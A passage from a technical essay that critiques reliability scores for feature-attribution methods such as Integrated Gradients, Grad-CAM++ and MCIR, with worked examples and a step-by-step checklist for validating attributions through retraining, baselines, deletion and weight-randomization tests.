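The theory also doesn't fully support the claim. Sengupta and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients gives copies of a feature equal attributions, and so satisfies the redundancy axiom, if swapping the copies changes neither the model's output nor the baseline. Training rarely produces a model that treats two copies identically, so the method has no general guarantee, as the linear models with duplicated features showed. Integrated Gradients can therefore fail the axiom, but this doesn't show that it usually does.

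Equal attributions for the two copies don't ensure a good redundancy score, because the main definition deletes the second copy's attribution from the explanation of the full input instead of adding it to the first copy's. It then compares the result with the explanation of an input that has only one copy.

In the earlier linear example, both copies of the duplicated measurement equal 2 and the prediction is 2. The paper does not specify which model should handle the shortened input. A natural choice is a linear model that makes the same prediction from one copy, so that copy gets an attribution of 2.

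| Weights | Attributions | Left after deletion | Drift | Score | Drift if the attributions are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (6, −5) | 12 and −10 | 12 | 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

The even split scores 0.5, while the model that ignores one copy gets a perfect score. But in their worked example, Sengupta and colleagues treat equal weights as reliable and weights of 10 and 0 as arbitrary favouritism. Adding the two attributions would remove the drift in all three rows, because completeness fixes their total.

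An appendix defines redundancy drift differently, by replacing one feature with a near copy of another and comparing the explanations before and after. This can penalise a correct explanation. For $F = x_1 + x_2$ at (2, −1), turning $x_2$ into a copy of $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to 4. With a baseline of zeros, the Integrated Gradients attributions correctly change from (2, −1) to (2, 2).

Sengupta and colleagues also present a theorem that the redundancy score approaches 1 as the copy becomes exact. The theorem assumes that the explanation behaves consistently when the features merge, which is the property in question.

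The paper is inconsistent about the fourth axiom. Gradient methods fail it in the main text, but Integrated Gradients passes under smoothness conditions in the appendix. Another result, on stability over time, favours Integrated Gradients. If attributions never change more than twice as fast as the inputs, and each input differs from the previous one by 0.01, the drift is at most 0.02 and ERI-T is at least 0.98. Integrated Gradients satisfies such a bound when the network's gradients change smoothly, but not in every ReLU network. Drift can also be large when the inputs jump.

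### No redundancy or time test for Grad-CAM++

The redundancy axiom concerns attributions to input features, and merging two features has no standard counterpart in a heatmap. Sengupta and colleagues therefore call the axiom ill-posed for Grad-CAM++, yet their summary table marks the method as failing it. A meaningful test could duplicate channels instead, as in the earlier splitting calculation.

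They give two reasons why the Grad-CAM++ heatmap might jump under small changes. The first is that its coefficients can grow without limit as their denominator approaches zero. This cannot happen in cells with positive gradients if the activations are non-negative, because the coefficients there never exceed 1/2, as the derivation of the weights showed. The second is that the ReLU in the weight formula switches a gradient on or off when its sign changes. But a gradient that passes smoothly through zero also enters the weight smoothly. Jumps are still possible in a ReLU network because the gradients themselves can change abruptly.

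Grad-CAM++ has scores only for noise (0.87) and checkpoints (0.77), both without margins of error. Integrated Gradients scores 0.94 and 0.89 in the same comparison, which is weak evidence that Grad-CAM++ is somewhat less stable in those two respects. Grad-CAM++ has no score for redundancy or time, so the claim that it breaks under them is untested.

### Perfect scores without information

An explanation that gives the same attributions to every input never drifts, so it scores 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledged this and tested how useful such explanations are. They trained a model on the features each explanation ranked highest and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for.

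| Explanation | ERI-T | $R^2$ with its top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.869 |
| Dependent only on the label | 0.630 | 0.728 |
| Average attributions for every input | 1.000 | 0.228 |
| Constant | 1.000 | −0.0002 |

They conclude that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, but that reliability alone is not enough. The table supports only the claim that reliability is not enough. The most useful explanation has the lowest temporal score, so a high score was evidently not necessary.

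The same problem affects MCIR, the Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio, which Sengupta and colleagues present as the most reliable method. An earlier version appeared in *Balancing Explainability-Accuracy of Complex Models* (2023). The 2026 paper defines it as

$$\mathrm{MCIR}_i = \frac{I(Y; X_i \mid X_{N})}{I(Y; X_i \mid X_{N}) + I(Y; X_i, X_{N})}$$

where $X_N$ is a small group of the features most correlated with $X_i$. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is what feature $i$ adds about the output $Y$ once its neighbours are known, and the last term is what they all provide together.

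According to a note to the results, MCIR's drift of zero in the benchmark holds by construction and was not measured. Under the paper's own redundancy axiom, it is doubtful that the drift is always zero. Suppose one feature carries 1 bit of information about the output and has no neighbours. Its MCIR is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If an exact copy is added, neither feature adds information beyond the other, so both get zero. Merging them brings the value back to 0.5. Under the deletion rule, this change is a drift of 0.5 and gives a score of 0.67.

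For the ice-cream stand, MCIR would give zero to both Celsius and Fahrenheit, although temperature determines the whole prediction. Sengupta and colleagues present such zeros as a strength, because no redundant feature gets spurious credit. But someone reading the scores would conclude that temperature was irrelevant. With Integrated Gradients, the scores for the two readings would still add up to the full change in the prediction from the baseline, as long as the baseline resets both.

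MCIR also cannot exceed 0.5, although the paper says that it approaches 1 for a feature with unique information. The information that feature $i$ adds is part of what the group provides together, so the last term in the denominator is never smaller than the numerator.

In October 2026, four of the five researchers published a more cautious account of the method. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) describe it as a measure of importance across a whole dataset. Its advantage was clearest when they added near-duplicate features, but comparisons with other methods on real data were mixed.

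### What remains useful

It is reasonable to expect a reason for a very different explanation when a bank's model, inputs and decision have barely changed. Separating noise, redundancy, model updates and shifts in the data also helps to locate the cause. Sengupta and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the lowest score alongside the average, because the average can hide a serious failure. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.1 still average 0.78.

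Stability between checkpoints can also help a developer choose which version of a model to keep. For ten training runs of a load-forecasting network, Sengupta and colleagues used it to choose among checkpoints with similar validation loss. The chosen checkpoints had an average stability score of 0.91. In six runs (seven according to the text), the chosen checkpoint also had the lowest loss, and in the others its loss was at most 1 to 2% higher. This is a modest use, and it doesn't assume that a stable explanation is correct.

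The best evidence for a redundancy problem comes from experiments in which Sengupta and colleagues gradually increased $\alpha$. As one EEG channel became a copy of another, Integrated Gradients gave the redundant channel less credit, but the credit stayed above a reference line of $1 - \alpha$, which reaches zero for an exact copy. The results for the activity sensors were similar. SHAP's credit also fell only partway, and it fluctuated more.

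These results show that Integrated Gradients does not automatically remove duplicates. Whether that is a failure depends on the standard, since an explanation of a model should give some credit to a copy the model uses. A note in the main text also describes the line as a reference rather than a requirement. The networks were not retrained for the tests, so making two channels alike gives a network inputs unlike those it was trained on. The tests therefore do not show how a network would have divided its weights between real duplicates.

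In another test, Sengupta and colleagues duplicated one axis of a motion sensor. Integrated Gradients gave 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. They count this as a fault because the method did not merge the two, but it is close to ideal by the standard of equal treatment they use elsewhere in the paper.

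## Checking an attribution before relying on it

An attribution can change because of the numerical integration, the baseline, the training run or the network itself. A series of checks can separate these causes, unlike a single stability score. The checks that take the least work mostly come first below.

| Step | What it detects | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | A method that answers a different question | The user wants to know about the data, or about changing an input, and the attribution describes the model's change from a baseline |
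| 2. Measure dependence and form groups | Features that can trade credit | The other features predict one feature almost perfectly |
| 3. Confirm the sum | Too few integration steps | The total is off by more than 5%, or single attributions move when the steps double |
| 4. Use a second baseline | Results that depend on an arbitrary reference | Two baselines meant to express the same comparison give different rankings |
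| 5. Retrain with several seeds | Splits that training settled by chance | Equally accurate models disagree about order or sign |
| 6. Copy a feature and retrain | How training divides credit between known duplicates | The total for the original and its copy differs from the original's earlier attribution |
| 7. Delete whole groups | Attributions that do not match the model's response | Deleting the top groups changes the output no more than deleting random ones |
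| 8. Randomize the weights | Maps that do not depend on what the model learned | The trained and randomized networks give similar signed maps |

Only steps 5 and 6 require retraining. Someone who cannot retrain can still describe the model in use, but cannot say whether the next update would change how it divides importance between correlated features.

### The question, the groups and the sum

The procedure may end at step 1. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the bank to run its model on changed inputs. A researcher looking for a biomarker needs a method that uses the correlations in the data, such as PatternLocal.

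For step 2, a table of pairwise correlations is a start, but it misses features that depend on a combination of others. A lender's data may contain debt, income and the ratio of the two. Any two of these determine the third, even if no pair is strongly correlated. Predicting each feature from all the others with a flexible model would reveal such dependence.

No single correlation cut-off for grouping features suits every dataset. Moving weight from one standardized feature to another raises the error five times as much at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.98, and whether the increase is detectable during training depends on the noise and the number of examples. Automatic clustering can also put two features with little in common into the same group, because each resembles a third. Expert knowledge helps, such as knowing that two columns measure the same physical quantity. It is best to fix the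 groups before looking at any attributions, because otherwise it is easy to choose the grouping that gives the most convenient answer.

*GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of step 3. It applies Integrated Gradients to a weather model with about 4.8 million input values, using the average climate as the baseline. For the 50 predictions with the largest errors, attributions computed with four integration steps accounted for a median of 96% of the change in output. Some predictions still missed the 5% limit, so the paper recommends eight integration steps where the hardware allows. It also compares each map with one computed from twice as many steps, which catches errors that cancel in the total.

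A percentage can mislead when the prediction is close to the baseline output. If the two outputs differ by only 0.01, a gap of 0.002 is 20% of that difference, although it may be too small to matter. The absolute gap should therefore appear beside the percentage.

### Retraining: five models and one prediction

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had unstable importance rankings. The survey used SHAP, but rankings from Integrated Gradients can be unstable for the same reason.

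The seeds in step 5 should change the initial weights, not only the order of the training examples. Apicella and colleagues often found fewer models close to the best accuracy when they varied the initial weights than when they varied the data order or dropout, but those models disagreed more about individual predictions. Attributions are comparable only for inputs on which the models roughly agree.

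Suppose five training runs produce the linear models below. Features 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, the input is (2, 1.8, 1), and the baseline is zero.

| Weights | Prediction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | 2.48 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) | 2.34 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 0.5 | 1.84 |
| (1.4, −0.4, 0.5) | 2.58 | 2.8 | −0.72 | 0.5 | 2.08 |
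| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.40 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.90 |
| (−0.3, 1.3, 0.5) | 2.24 | −0.6 | 2.34 | 0.5 | 1.74 |

The models are equally accurate for practical purposes. If the first two features are standardized with a correlation of 0.99 and an even split fits best, their errors differ by less than 2% of the target's variance. Every row also passes step 3, because its attributions add up to the prediction. But the attribution of feature 1 ranges from −0.6 to 2.8, while the total for the pair stays between 1.74 and 2.08. The total varies slightly because the two readings are not identical.

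Caraker and colleagues propose a test for whether the order of two features is stable across models. They take the difference between the two features' attributions in each model, then divide the average difference by its standard error. They call the pair unstable if the result is below 1.96 in absolute value. With only five models, 2.78 is a safer threshold, from Student's t distribution. Features 1 and 2 differ by 0.25 on average, with a standard error of 1.11, so the result is 0.23 and the pair is unstable. Even if 0.25 is the true difference, their formula for ensemble size implies that we would have to average over about 260 models to get the order right 95% of the time. The pair's total exceeds the attribution of feature 3 by 1.41 on average, with a standard error of 0.06, so that order is stable.

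| Statement | May it be reported? |
|---|---|
| Compared with zero, features 1 and 2 together raised the prediction by about 1.7 to 2.1 | Yes |
| Features 1 and 2 together contributed more than feature 3 | Yes |
| In the model now in use, feature 1 added 2.8 and feature 2 subtracted 0.72 | Yes, if the model is the third one and the report says so |
| Feature 1 mattered more than feature 2 | No, this is true of only three of the five models |
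| Feature 2 lowers the outcome | No, its sign changes between models, and an attribution is not a causal effect |

How much the group total varies between models depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (2, 0, 0), which resets only one of the correlated features, the pair's total ranges from −0.72 to 2.34. With (1.9, 1.9, 0), both features start close to their actual values, and the total ranges from −0.16 to 0.18. This range is as narrow as with a baseline of zeros, but the total's sign is uncertain. A group total is informative only if it is large compared with its variation between models.

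The retrained models can also improve the groups from step 2. In the table, feature 2's attribution falls whenever feature 1's rises. Two features that show this pattern across seeds probably belong in the same group, even if their correlation coefficient is low.

### What a group total leaves out

An engineer cannot use a group total to decide which of two sensors to repair. The total also doesn't show whether the individual attributions have opposite signs. In the third model, 2.8 and −0.72 add up to 2.08. The fifth model has a similar total with the signs reversed.

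Opposite signs inside a group are sometimes appropriate, as in the earlier example of a sensor that cancels noise, where the attributions of 4 and −3 added up to the signal. But a group can also contain features that push the prediction in opposite directions for separate reasons. Income and debt, for example, may be correlated because richer people borrow more. If one applicant's income lowers the predicted risk by 3 points and their debt raises it by 3, a "finances" group totals zero and looks irrelevant.

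Reporting the sum of the absolute attributions beside the signed total shows this. In the third model, the absolute sum is 3.52 and the signed total is 2.08, while both are 1.9 in the model with equal weights. The absolute sum should not replace the signed one. Lucatelli and colleagues ranked their 166 weather fields, each a variable at one of two input times, by absolute attributions summed over the globe. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative regions from cancelling, but it can also raise the rank of a field whose attributions are mostly scattered noise.

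### Copying a feature and deleting groups

In step 6, the user adds an exact copy of one column, retrains with the same seeds, and computes the attributions again with both copies reset in the baseline. If the column is feature 3, the two copies should still receive about 0.5 between them. Training with a penalty on squared weights would give each 0.25. Feature 3 could then rank below another feature, although the model relies on its information as much as before. This test shows how far to trust the ranking of other features that have near-copies in the data. Retraining with a column of random numbers instead of the copy is a useful control, because any extra column can change what a network learns.

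Step 7 sets a whole group of features to its baseline values and compares the change in the model's output with the group's total attribution. In a linear model the two are always equal, so the test is informative only for nonlinear models. If a group has a large total attribution but removing it barely changes the output, another group probably contains a substitute. Merging the two groups and repeating the test would confirm this.

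Lucatelli and colleagues deleted whole weather fields in order of their attributions and compared the effect with two controls, deletion in random order and deletion by the size of the input values. The second control would reveal whether the attributions merely follow large input values. They never deleted the latest value of the target variable, because their model copies it directly to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked good. Deleting the fields with the largest attributions changed the predictions more than either control did.

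The evidence has two weaknesses. The test replaced values with the mean, which was also the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so the test and the method share an assumption. The same variable at two times six hours apart also counted as two separate fields, although the two are often nearly the same. Replacing both together would have been a stronger test.

Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter alternative, remove and retrain, which trains a new model after removing the highest-ranked features from the data. The new model is therefore not tested on inputs unlike its training data. But it can also learn to rely on a copy of a removed feature, so removing features one at a time would make each copy look useless. If a whole group of correlated features is removed, a fall in accuracy shows that the group held information unavailable elsewhere. That result describes the data as much as the original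 model.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo et al. (2018) introduced the best-known form of step 8 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass, barely did.

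The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps still looked much like the originals after several blocks of layers had random weights. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ helps to explain the difference. With a black baseline, this factor is zero across the black background of a handwritten digit, so the map outlines the digit whatever the network's weights are. Later summaries of the 2018 result therefore conflict. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as passing, while Lucatelli and colleagues write that earlier literature found it to perform poorly.

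Later work casts doubt on using the randomization test to rank methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that noise gets close to the best possible score under a common measure of image similarity, because two unrelated noise maps do not resemble each other. The test therefore gives noisy methods better scores. When randomization starts from the top, the lower layers also stay intact, so features that those layers do not respond to remain irrelevant. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past the random weights, and the class scores can stay similar, in which case a faithful map should too. In the paper's masking test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than Integrated Gradients, despite failing the 2018 check.

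The choice of images also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the sanity check on this task.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the procedure. It recommends keeping the signs, randomizing from the input upwards or all at once, and averaging each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image. A second version drops the comparison of maps and measures how much their complexity rises:

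$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions, $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map after full randomization. Noise no longer has an advantage, because its entropy is already high and cannot rise much. But the histogram ignores where the values are, so a map that moves to a different part of the image with the same values scores zero. None of the ten methods tested was best across all the tasks.

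Some recent work does not follow these revisions. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized ten layers and measured change as one minus the absolute correlation between maps, which would be zero even if every sign in a map flipped. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16, but treated the test as one diagnostic among others and acknowledged the test's shortcomings.

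The check by Lucatelli and colleagues is a better model to follow. They randomized all the weights at once with five seeds and kept the signs. They then compared the trained network's map with each random network's map, and compared the random networks' maps with each other to see how much similarity the architecture alone produces. The random networks' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's, so training had clearly changed the explanation. The maps also had almost no correlation with the input.

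Passing a randomization test is still weak evidence that an attribution is reliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using randomized networks as a null hypothesis for interpretability findings in general, but describes ruling out findings that also appear in those networks as a low bar. The (6, −5) model and the model with equal weights would both pass, since randomizing the weights would change either explanation.

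### Comparing heatmaps with Grad-CAM and masking

For Grad-CAM++, the redundant features are channels, which users can seldom group by meaning. Two comparisons are more practical.

1. Compute Grad-CAM for the same layer and class, with code that keeps negative gradients. A region that is bright in Grad-CAM++ and dark in Grad-CAM may be one where channels cancel.
2. Mask the bright region, run the network again, and compare the change in the score with the change after masking other regions of the same size.

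The second comparison is needed because both methods give each channel a single weight, so they can agree on a region that the network does not use. If masking a bright region barely changes the score, either the network does not use that region or another region can replace it. In a photograph of three dogs, covering one may have no effect, while covering all three removes the evidence. Masking the bright regions together distinguishes the two cases. Repeating the test with a different fill, such as a blurred copy of the image instead of a flat colour, helps rule out the possibility that the network is responding to the edges of the mask.

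Masking takes much longer than either gradient method. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, covered patches 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averaged the drop in the output. This took about two hours per image for 60 models, or about two minutes per image for each model.

### Agreement across architectures

The same study measured how much explanations depend on the choice of network. The researchers used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They froze each network and trained only a few final layers, repeating the training ten times with different initial weights and data splits.

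Grad-CAM maps from different runs of the same architecture were similar, with an average correlation of 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. The overlap of the top 5% of pixels was lower, from 0.41 for DenseNet161 to 0.81 for VGG16, so two highly correlated maps can still highlight different spots. Maps from networks trained from scratch would probably be less stable, because the frozen layers in these runs produced identical feature maps every time.

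Agreement was much weaker across architectures. Correlations between Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate, even after the researchers averaged the ten maps from each architecture, which removes much of the variation between seeds. Correlations between the masking maps were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. The masking comparison used one model per architecture, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

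Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between the networks. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. The VGG networks apparently did this, since their predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity after controlling for quality, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks. Like correlation between features, the correlation between the two ratings let different models reach similar accuracy in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this kind of disagreement from retraining noise and finds that different types of models can produce different attributions even when their predictions match.

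A claim about which parts of an image make it look real to people requires agreement across architectures, so Grad-CAM on a single network cannot support it, even if the maps are stable between seeds. This agreement is unnecessary if the claim is only about one deployed network.

The best method also varies with the network. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets. They ranked the methods on six measures of faithfulness, localization and stability, then averaged each method's ranks, so a lower average is better.

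| Network and images | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5.50 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| ResNet-50, CT scans | 6.06 | 7.78 | 6.67 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 6.67 | 2.17 | 6.17 |
| ViT-Base, CT scans | 6.17 | 4.00 | 6.67 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 5.67 | 6.17 | 5.33 |
| CLIP, CT scans | 6.50 | 4.22 | 4.44 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank of all 11 methods for photographs and the worst for CT scans. The methods' rankings also differed between ViT-Base and the version of CLIP tested, which have the same basic architecture but different training. More faithful methods were not consistently more stable, so a good score on one measure does not imply a good score on the other.

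The benchmark is less informative about Integrated Gradients than it appears, because the researchers rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which removes the signs and breaks completeness. One of the six measures uses the map to predict how the output changes when random noise alters the image, but a rescaled map cannot give any pixel a negative effect. This may be partly why that measure barely separated the methods. The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM++.

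### Reporting the result

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It includes the baseline, path and number of steps, the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, and any change to the values before display, such as taking absolute values or clipping. It also includes the method's axioms, how it treats absent features, the random seeds, a randomization check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that apply. If features are correlated, the report should also list the groups, the reason for each grouping, and the range of each group's total attribution across the retrained models.

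Two methods may still disagree after the earlier checks. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then repeating each calculation with more steps or samples. Only a difference that remains counts as a real disagreement. An Integrated Gradients map and a Grad-CAM++ map usually fail the first check, because Integrated Gradients assigns credit to pixels and Grad-CAM++ assigns it to cells of a late layer.
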